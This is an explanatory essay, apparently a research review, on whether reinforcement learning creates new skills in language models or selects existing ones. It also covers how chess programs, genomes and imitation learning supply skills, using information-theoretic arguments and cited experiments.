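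Irrelevant tokens alone can't explain the gap. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the algorithm doesn't subtract the average, a policy-gradient update uses only the correct answers in the current batch and makes them more likely. One step of supervised fine-tuning on those answers, irrelevant tokens included, produces the same update. But GRPO draws new answers after every update, so accidental features of one batch are unlikely to recur in the next, whereas Chaudhry's fine-tuning went over a fixed set of answers several times. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, while fine-tuning on correct answers doesn't use them.

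Sampling new answers during training seems to explain part of the difference. The method in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* draws its answers from the current model, which may be why it kept up with reward training. On puzzles the base model sometimes solved, Chaudhry's fine-tuned model trailed GRPO by 10.9 points, and sampling answers in three rounds instead of one recovered 3.2 of them. The rest of the gap could exist because GRPO sampled new answers 300 times or because it learned from failures. Chaudhry's experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one kind of puzzle and one base model.

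## Whether reward training creates skills or selects existing ones

After reward training, a model solves many problems that its base model usually fails. The training may have taught it something new, or made it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The 13-parameter experiment favours the second explanation, because the 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, which can't hold much mathematics. Researchers have tested more directly whether base models already have the ability by giving them many attempts, better sampling or outside steering.

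### The repeated-attempt test

The test that researchers use most, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After reward training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages 96%, while the trained model averages 50%. Training made correct answers to A more likely and eliminated correct answers to B, without making any new problem solvable, so the base model overtakes the trained model as the number of attempts grows.

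Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, testing Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

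The gap also widened as training went on. These are the scores of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training on competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
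| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A crossover shows that the trained model can no longer solve some problems, but not that the base model could solve every problem the trained model still solves. To check this, Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

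The paper also reports that the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's answers as the most typical of its own, but it checked this on only two problems.

### Lucky guesses and limited attempts

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems left after they excluded an unclear case and those that were easy to guess. The crossover also appeared in programming, where luck is less likely to produce a correct answer because a program has to pass a set of tests.

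The limited number of attempts is a more basic problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all of the first 256. The starting model might therefore have been able to solve the one new programming problem, and the trained models might still be able to solve some of the problems they "lost". With enough attempts, any model that gives every token some probability would solve every problem, even if it picked tokens at random, so the test can only show what a model solves within a given number of attempts.

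The crossover doesn't always occur either. Yue and colleagues tried six reward-training algorithms on the seven-billion-parameter model. With 256 attempts on the MATH-500 test, all six trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. On the new competition problems, one trained model scored 69.7% and the base model 69.1%, a difference of about five problems out of 821. These gains are too small to show that training created new skills, but they don't fit a general rule that training narrows what a model can solve.

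A low score on one attempt can also understate what a base model can do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses many attempts per problem because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between samples. It also reports that the worked examples in a prompt can change scores substantially. Some of the improvement from reward training may therefore come from learning to present answers properly.

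### Getting the gains without reward

If reward training mostly makes a model's likely answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without any training or reward. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

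This differs from the common practice of lowering the *temperature*, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening word has a 40% chance and leads to a single answer, while another has a 60% chance and leads to three answers, each with a 20% chance overall. Squaring the probabilities of the opening words favours the second word, but squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours the first, because 0.4² is 0.16 and three times 0.2² is 0.12.

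No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. A rule based on the two versions' probabilities then decides which to keep. Repeating this as the answer grew took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows the share of problems solved with one final answer:

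| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

In mathematics, power sampling produced about 86% of the gain from GRPO, and lowering the temperature alone produced more than half of that gain. Power sampling did better than GRPO in programming, but the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics problems. Power sampling also did much better on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it had barely improved the model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

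In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce trained models' reasoning by steering their base models. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that made it write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different token, the researchers used the trained model's internal state to pick a type and applied the change for that type to the base model.

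For four models trained by reward, this steering closed an average of 76% of the gap between base and trained model while changing only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For five others, all of which had learned at least partly from worked solutions, it closed about 11%. Choosing the type of sentence at random closed 20 to 28% in the two pairs where Venhoff and colleagues tried it, so steering in general doesn't explain the result. They conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model *when* to use reasoning steps it already knows.

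This is good evidence for the smaller models, but on the two harder tests, steering closed only 49 to 60% of the gap for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The largest model went from 61.1% to 81.8% on MATH-500, while the trained version scored 95.8%. The remaining gap could reflect new skill or imperfect steering. Steering also relied on the trained model at every token, so the signal for when to use each skill may itself contain a lot of information.

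### Random and wrong rewards

Like Mao and colleagues, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested random rewards, along with several other flawed ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The gains were surprisingly close to those from real rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
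| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random, half the time) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code in more of its answers, something it already did often before training. It had no means of running the code and had to predict the output itself. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and it got 60.9% of those right, against 28% of the rest. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain disappeared.

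They trace the effect of random rewards to a feature of GRPO called *clipping*, which limits how far training can push a token's probability before the model writes new answers. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a 1% probability reaches it at 1.2%, but a token at 90% would reach it only at 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, so clipping favours tokens that were already likely. Without clipping, random rewards raised or lowered the model's score by chance.

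The effect depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues tested eight more models, and random or wrong rewards almost never helped those outside the Qwen family. The two OLMo-2 models made large gains only when rewarded for correct answers. The Python habit could hurt even a Qwen model, as Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 41.6% to 22.2% when it was made to begin with Python. But the model family doesn't settle the outcome, since Mao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on some versions of OLMo-2. What a model has learned before reward training seems to matter more than who made it.

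Some of the gains may come from memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeats the experiments with random and inverted rewards and attributes unreliable results to test questions in the models' earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that these rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It uses training problems from datasets that aren't on the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's sources, but the model may still have seen the test questions.

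Results on newer questions fit the memorisation account. On the 2024 AIME, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly worked better, and the other kinds changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models do not necessarily mean the models have become more capable.

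Rewards for correct answers seem to do more. With these rewards, the model first used Python more, then less as it got better at solving problems in words. It also improved when only answers without Python could earn a reward. Shao and colleagues take the fall in Python use as a sign of real learning, but it could also mean that training selected a better habit that took longer to find.

### Searching near a trained model

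In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced reward training with random guessing. They made up to 5,000 copies of a trained language model and added a little random noise to each copy's parameters. They scored every copy on the training problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each new question by vote. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat the reward-training methods GRPO and PPO on models with up to eight billion parameters.

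Choosing one copy from 5,000 takes 12.3 bits, and choosing a group of 50 takes about 400. The scores can't add more information than this to the final system, because the noise was random and the researchers fixed the rest of the procedure in advance. If 400 bits are enough to find a model near the original that is good at math, earlier training must have supplied nearly everything else.

The method works only if good copies are common. Larger models had a higher share of them, and each good copy tended to be better at some tasks and worse at others. The method didn't improve a very small model, GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, and did almost nothing for models without earlier training.

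In a small controlled experiment, Gan and Isola also found that the results of the search depended on the network's training data. They looked for copies of a network that could continue a particular straight line. They found none near an untrained network, but some copies did well near a network trained to continue many kinds of curve. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so searching couldn't improve it.

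This may also help explain why training with random rewards can improve scores. On some tasks, most random changes to the parameters improve the score, so an update in an arbitrary direction may help by chance.

The comparison with reward training makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because voting helps any model. On one arithmetic task, voting over 50 answers also raised the models trained with PPO and GRPO to about 79%. Much of the method's gain also came from correcting the format of answers. On GSM8K, 19 points came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong. *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* adds that good copies can be common but still hard to find. There, searching along a few fixed directions did better than the broader search on two sets of problems and worse on two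 others.

### Coverage

All these methods need the base model to give good answers enough probability, which is known as *coverage*. Reward training has nothing to reinforce until the model first succeeds, so the number of attempts limits how rare a success it can learn from. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had spent all 5.3 million of its scored answers on a single problem that the base model solved once in 5.3 million attempts on average, the chance of seeing at least one success would have been 63%. A success that rare corresponds to about 22 bits of information. An answer that requires 40 bits, or about one success in a trillion attempts, is out of reach unless something else first makes it more likely.

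Good text prediction doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a certain kind of proof, and a model gives the key step a probability of 2⁻³⁰. This adds 30 bits to the model's prediction error on that document, but only 0.003 bits per document on average. The missing step barely affects the model's overall error, yet reward training would need about a billion attempts to find it.

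Yue and colleagues make this argument informally. There are far more possible texts than moves in a game of Go, so a model would have no realistic hope of learning to reason from scratch by reward. Starting from a base model makes learning from reward possible because the base model already produces sensible answers. It also limits the search, since answers very unlike the base model's usual ones are nearly always nonsense and earn no reward.

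### When selection adds up to something new

Coverage limits a single round of selection much more than a series of them. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. As with the 20-choice lock, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is only 0.1%. Suppose developers first reward the model on tasks with one or two steps, where it succeeds often, until it gets each step right 90% of the time. If that accuracy carries over to the 20-step task, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts, as on the lock.

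The model has a new skill by the repeated-attempt test. But at every stage, training only raised the probability of something the model already did half the time. Whether reward training creates skills can therefore depend on whether we consider the single steps or the whole task, because a long chain of familiar steps can count as a new capability.

*Curriculum* training uses this idea by controlling the order or difficulty of the tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Random search can also proceed in rounds. In MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, Gan and Isola trained one model on the answers of the best copies, then searched again around that model. After four rounds, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model scored 92.9% on GSM8K, while another search method using the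 same computing power stayed just below 89%. The second round can reach models too far from the original for the first to find. GSM8K is too easy to show whether this leads to new kinds of reasoning, and Gan and Isola leave open how far their original method can go beyond the base model's abilities.

Selection of existing skills explains most of the gains from short training on mathematics, especially with Qwen models. That doesn't settle what much longer training on varied tasks can do. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the computing power that open-source projects use, and a model that builds on its own improvements can become very different from its base model.

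### Where the content came from

If reward training mainly selects existing skills, it supplies few bits of information about a skill, and the model learned the rest by predicting text. Much of that text came from people who had checked their sums or run their programs, so it already contained information about what works. In that case, reward only helps the model pick out the useful part.

Those few bits can still make a useless system useful. A base model that gets one answer in 256 right is little help to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Picking it out takes eight bits, and someone has to supply them for every new problem. Reward training can do much of this selection in advance, so that the user needs only one answer and no checker.

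## Skills written in by programmers and by genomes

Some systems have a skill before they have seen any data or received any reward, because a programmer or a genome supplied the information in advance. A chess program can play well in its first game, and a spider can hunt without having watched another spider do it.

### From a table of moves to a formula

The simplest way to write down a skill is a table that lists the right action for every situation. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or contains a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. Each move can be stored in four bits, so the whole table takes up less than ten kilobytes. If every entry is correct, a program that looks up its moves in the table never loses.

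Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, far too many to list in a table. Programmers therefore write an *evaluation function*, a formula that gives any position a score. The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. A crude formula might give nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn. These few numbers replace the table, but they leave out everything else about the position, such as whether the queen is trapped, so programmers add terms for other chess concepts.

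The open-source program Stockfish relied on such a formula until 2020. *Chess AI* (2021) lists concepts in it such as where the pieces stand, how active they are, and whether the game has reached its final phase. Experts supplied the concepts, but the developers also tuned the formula with Fishtest, a system in which versions of Stockfish play each other on volunteers' computers, so even the handwritten evaluation contained information from game results.

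On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could score positions instead (*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). Its inputs are basic facts about where the pieces stand, and nobody tells it which patterns matter. Stockfish 12, released later that year, used the network by default. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts its lead over Stockfish 11 at 130 points on chess's Elo rating scale, which means an expected score of about 68%, counting a draw as half a win. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) attributes only about 80 points to the network. The difference may be due to other changes, since the developers also retuned the rest of the program.

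The handwritten formula remained available as an option for three more years. By the time the developers deleted it in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in a forum post, *SF wiki exploration*. A player that much weaker can expect to score about 19%. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor. The new evaluation accounts for only part of the program's progress. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, a difference of 945 points.

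### Why writing skills by hand stops scaling

For each term in a handwritten formula, someone has to notice a pattern, describe it exactly and decide how much it is worth. The terms also affect each other, because a strong bishop may matter less when the opponent's king is safe. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no expert can assign a value to all of them.

Testing doesn't remove the problem, because a small improvement barely changes the results. A change worth two Elo points raises the expected score by about 0.3 percentage points, so it takes tens of thousands of games to distinguish it from luck. Training a network adjusts all its parameters together, using scores for millions of positions. *Chess AI* reports that the network learned to predict the score the handwritten formula would give after looking some moves ahead. Much of the experts' knowledge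 therefore passed into the network that replaced their formula. The network was about twice as slow as the formula, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for this.

Programmers still hand-code the part of Stockfish that looks ahead. At its core, it applies one short rule to every position, whereas judging a position involves a huge number of exceptions. Hand-coding works well for the first kind of task and badly for the second. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes a similar course in the history of AI, where explicitly programmed intelligence dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s before networks that learn from data overtook it.

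### Compiling a program into a network

A person or a program can set a neural network's parameters directly instead of having the network learn them. For example, a programmer can write the table for noughts and crosses into a network with 27 inputs, one for each of the three possible states of each square. Nine of these inputs are on for any board. The programmer adds one unit for each row of the table, with a connection of strength 1 from each of the nine inputs that match that row's board. The unit's inputs add up to 9 if the board matches exactly and to at most 8 otherwise. If each unit switches on only above 8.5, exactly one responds to each board. A final connection from that unit to the right move lets the network play perfectly without any training.

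*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the parameters of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The programmer writes in a small language called RASP, whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. A step that gathers information from other places in the text becomes an attention layer, which does the same job in a trained model, and a step that works on one place at a time becomes a layer of ordinary units.

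The researchers built Tracr to test tools for working out how networks work inside. Because they know exactly how a compiled network works, they can check whether a tool explains it correctly. They say that RASP can't express everything a real transformer does, that compiled networks are inefficient, and that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model this way. Even a better compiler would only turn a program into parameters, without adding to what the programmer knew, so someone would first have to write a program that can hold a conversation.

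### Who did the work behind the table?

A program that looks up its moves in a table doesn't calculate what they lead to. tailcalled accepts that such a system need not be consequentialist, even if its table lists the expected value of every action and it always picks the highest. tailcalled argues that the consequentialism then lies in whoever computed the table. This is clearly right for a typical noughts-and-crosses table, because to fill it in, someone has to follow each possible move to the end of the game and keep the moves that don't lose.

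It is less clear when someone derives a program from a specification by proof. Suppose we want the largest whole number that divides both *a* and *b*. Any number that divides both also divides the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*, and any number that divides *b* and this remainder also divides *a*. We can therefore replace *a* and *b* with *b* and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The remainders keep shrinking, so the method always finishes. The proof shows that it works for every pair of numbers, without testing any.

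tailcalled could reply that the proof predicts the program's results, and that the mathematician chose this program because of that prediction. Mathematicians also often try several approaches before they find one that works. But some derivations involve no such choice. If Fahrenheit temperatures are defined by *F* = 1.8*C* + 32, subtracting 32 and dividing by 1.8 gives a formula for converting them to Celsius. Nobody has to compare this formula with others or ask how well each would do.

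The numbers 1.8 and 32 came from the definition of the scale, just as the lock's combination came from the locksmith who chose it. Practising algebra and the natural selection that produced the human brain may explain, instead of the numbers, how the person became able to derive formulas.

So programs need reward information somewhere in their history, since a specification is information about which answers count as right. But like the machine with the lock's sequence in its code, they don't have to receive it as reward, and they keep their skill without new information as long as the task stays the same. Improving that skill can require new information. Stockfish, for example, improved over the years with the help of new test games and training data.

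### What animals can do at birth

Many young animals have skills that they seem to have had too little time to learn. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. By contrast, Zador mentions an image system that needed more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night.

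Animals might instead learn quickly from what they see and hear, without labels. Zador doubts that this could be enough, because many animals function well after a day of life or less. His example of a squirrel that jumps between trees within months of birth is weaker evidence, because the squirrel has had plenty of time to practise.

The best evidence he cites comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Young raised by mothers of another species later build burrows like those of their biological parents. They can't have copied these from their foster mothers, so the difference between the species must be inherited. Each mouse may still learn something about digging from experience.

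In many cases, the genome supplies a framework and experience fills in facts that a genome can't contain because they differ from one lifetime to the next. Young rats form a map of their surroundings on their first trip out of the nest, using brain cells that respond to particular places. They inherit the tendency to form the map but learn the places on it. In a similar example from Zador, a fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to find out where the local fruit grows.

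Genomes also provide rewards that animals learn from. Blood attracts sharks and fox urine repels rats without any learning. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as two nested learning processes, in which a slow outer process shapes a fast inner one. In animals, natural selection is the outer process and learning during a lifetime is the inner one. So even a skill an animal learns entirely by reward depends on earlier selection, which determined what the animal finds rewarding.

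### A genome too small for a wiring list

Zador calculates how much information it would take to specify every connection in a human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Identifying the target neuron of each connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. Specifying them all therefore takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the strength of each connection.

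The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. There are four possible letters, so each one carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. A list of every connection between the brain's neurons would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

A genome has room to list every connection in a small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold that table more than 2,000 times over. A complete table is practical for the worm's wiring, as it is for noughts and crosses, but the human brain is far too large for one.

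Larger genomes must therefore contain rules for building a brain. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, can wire a grid of any size. The bottleneck rules out a genome that specifies the human brain connection by connection, but it doesn't show that animals inherit little skill. As the 13-parameter experiment showed, a few well-chosen numbers can make a large difference if the rest of the system is already in place. Zador suspects that a small genome is an advantage because it favours general rules. He notes that human genomes could have been much bigger, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

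### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can specify a skilled network. They used two networks, one to do the task and a much smaller one to act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces the large network.

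To find a good genome, the researchers repeated three steps:

1. They trained the large network on its task for a short time.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's connections as closely as it could.
3. They rebuilt the large network from the small one and started again.

They then measured how well the rebuilt network did before any further training. In the table, compression is the number of parameters in the large network divided by the number in the genome:

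| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% | 10% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% | 10% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% | 10% |

The smallest genome had 613 parameters. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connections of a rebuilt digit-recognition network, its accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on which neurons were connected and how strongly. In the video game BeamRider, networks compressed about 3,500-fold still played almost perfectly from the start.

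Compression sometimes improved what the networks learned. In one test, networks had to make a simulated cheetah run forward as fast as possible. Networks trained in the ordinary way often found odd solutions, such as making the cheetah slide along on its back, while the compressed ones made it run normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. But a genome for handwritten digits slightly slowed a network that was learning to recognise clothes.

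The experiment shows that a compact set of rules can contain a skill, but not that natural selection could find those rules. The researchers used gradient descent and copied what each network had learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge is not how inheritance works in nature. The compression is also far below the factor of 600,000 for the human brain, although they argue that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

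### How fast selection adds information

A genome's information about the environment comes from natural selection. Zador compares evolution to reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. This reward is very sparse, since each life yields only one number. In *Information Geometry 8*, the mathematician John Baez describes evolution as a transfer of information from the world to the species, and he treats the species as making guesses that can be wrong.

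In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit on this transfer that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has *n* offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring per pair, only half can survive to replace their parents, and choosing half of a group takes one bit. Worden counts information by its visible effects. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to blue eyes only.

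At one bit per generation, and assuming 25 years per generation, the human lineage would have gained at most about 80,000 bits (ten kilobytes) in the last two million years. Worden concludes that the human brain must contain very little new design compared with what earlier mammals already had.

The physicist David MacKay calculated a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome has *G* binary digits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. MacKay found that a population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but around √*G* bits if reproduction mixes the parents' genomes.

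Suppose *G* is 10,000 and the digits start out random. Individuals then have 5,000 good digits on average, with a typical spread of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040. Mixing the survivors' genomes produces children who also average about 5,040, with nearly the same spread as the original population, so the next round of selection can add almost another 40. Without mixing, the children are copies of their parents, and the population soon runs out of differences to select from.

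Worden objects that fitness isn't a sum. A cell needs a whole chain of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme doesn't work, the others are useless. MacKay assumes the 20-choice lock has a display that counts the right choices, while Worden thinks biology is closer to a lock that only opens or stays shut. This objection is good for complex organs that need many parts at once, but weaker when each gene makes a small difference by itself. If every good digit raises fitness by 1%, the effects multiply instead of adding up, but the same individuals are still the fittest.

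### A general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on how genes affect fitness. They imagine evolution running many times under the same conditions, with and without selection, and measure how much the results differ:

*D* = Σ_u ψ(*u*) log₂(ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*)).

Here *u* is a possible outcome, ψ(*u*) is its probability with selection, and φ(*u*) is its probability without. If selection always puts the same letters in *n* places in the genome and leaves the rest to chance, *D* is 2*n* bits. The increase per generation is at most

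Δ*D* ≤ *kNC*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *k* is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. *C* measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is zero if they all have the same expected number of offspring, and one bit if half of them have none and the rest share the reproduction equally.

The factor *N* explains how evolution can exceed one bit per generation. Selection influences who becomes a parent of each new individual, so in a population of 10,000 it acts at least 10,000 times per generation. But a population comes close to the limit only when selection is weak. Suppose one individual out of 100 has a useful new gene, reproduction is asexual, and selection is so strong that only this individual has offspring. The limit is then 664 bits, but the population gains only 6.6. This gain equals *C*, so the old rule of one bit per unit of *C* holds in this extreme case.

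Hledík and colleagues calculate that humans could in theory have gained 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity, in about a million generations. This rate of 600 bits per generation assumes that people differed only slightly in how many offspring they had. They consider such a gain unlikely because some selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier gains. The true rate depends on how many traits are the sum of many small genetic effects. They cite genetic studies that find such traits are common, which favours rates above Worden's for those traits. Worden's low figure may be closer to the true rate for a new organ that needs all its parts at once.

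Nobody knows how much information the human genome contains. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a rough minimum of 49 megabytes, based on 7% of the genome, but calls this interpretation naive.

### Keeping what selection has gained

Unlike a stored program, a genome loses information if selection stops. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a LessWrong post, puts the error rate in mammals at about one in 100 million letters per generation. At that rate, each copy of the human genome contains about 30 new errors. Selection has to keep removing harmful errors to preserve the skills a species already has.

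Maintaining information in a genome can take surprisingly little selection. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. Selection was so weak that it maintained only 0.088 bits per gene, so the good version was present about two thirds of the time instead of half. Across all the genes this added up to 88 bits, and the individuals had far more good genes than chance would produce. Maintaining this information required a *C* of only 0.0012 bits per generation.

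Innate skills are the best case for tailcalled's view, because natural selection selects by results. They fit the historical reading of the claim, since the information has a consequentialist root. Another reading requires the system itself to receive the information as reward. That is true of the lineage, if we count offspring as reward, but not of the individual animal. A young spider catches its first prey using information that came from the survival of its ancestors. The same distinction applies to the reading that requires information to keep arriving. An animal can keep an innate skill for life without further reward, but its descendants will gradually lose the skill unless selection continues.

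## Skills copied by imitation and distillation

A learner can copy a skill from an unrelated agent, whereas a genome passes skills only from parents to offspring. In *imitation learning*, a system learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour of a skilled agent, the demonstrator. In *distillation*, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Neither method requires rewarding the learner.

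### Predicting the next action

A recording consists of situations *x* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in each. The most common method, *behaviour cloning*, looks for the policy π that minimises

Σ log₂(1/π(*a* | *x*)),

where the sum runs over all recorded actions and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. Each term is the learner's surprise at the action, in bits. With tokens in place of actions, this is also the loss that developers use to train base models on text and to fine-tune them on example answers.

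The formula contains no reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, don't assume that the demonstrator is skilled, and they prove only how close a copy comes to the original. The skill gets into the recording because a skilled demonstrator's choices depend on what works. Suppose one person records the right sequence for the 20-choice lock, and another records 20 coin tosses. Each recording surprises a new learner by 20 bits, so the loss is the same, but those bits are information about the lock only in the first recording.

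A demonstration can carry far more information than a score because it shows what to do at every step. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so each choice provides up to 4.9 bits, and a player's 40 moves in one game provide up to 196 bits. The result of the game, which is a win, a draw or a loss, provides at most 1.6 bits. A beginner who loses every game gets almost no information from the results, but can still learn from a record of a strong player's moves.

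### How small errors compound

An imitator learns only about situations the demonstrator faced. One mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a model trained to imitate human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the road at each step, and then stays off because its training examples never show a driver getting back on. On average, it spends 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive. If it could return immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

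Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, the task lasts *T* steps, and the copier makes the wrong choice in a share *ε* of the situations the demonstrator meets. Then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + *T*²*ε*.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some tasks the extra cost really does grow this fast. They propose a remedy called DAgger, which repeats these steps:

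1. Train a copier on the recordings.
2. Let the copier act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the recordings and train again.

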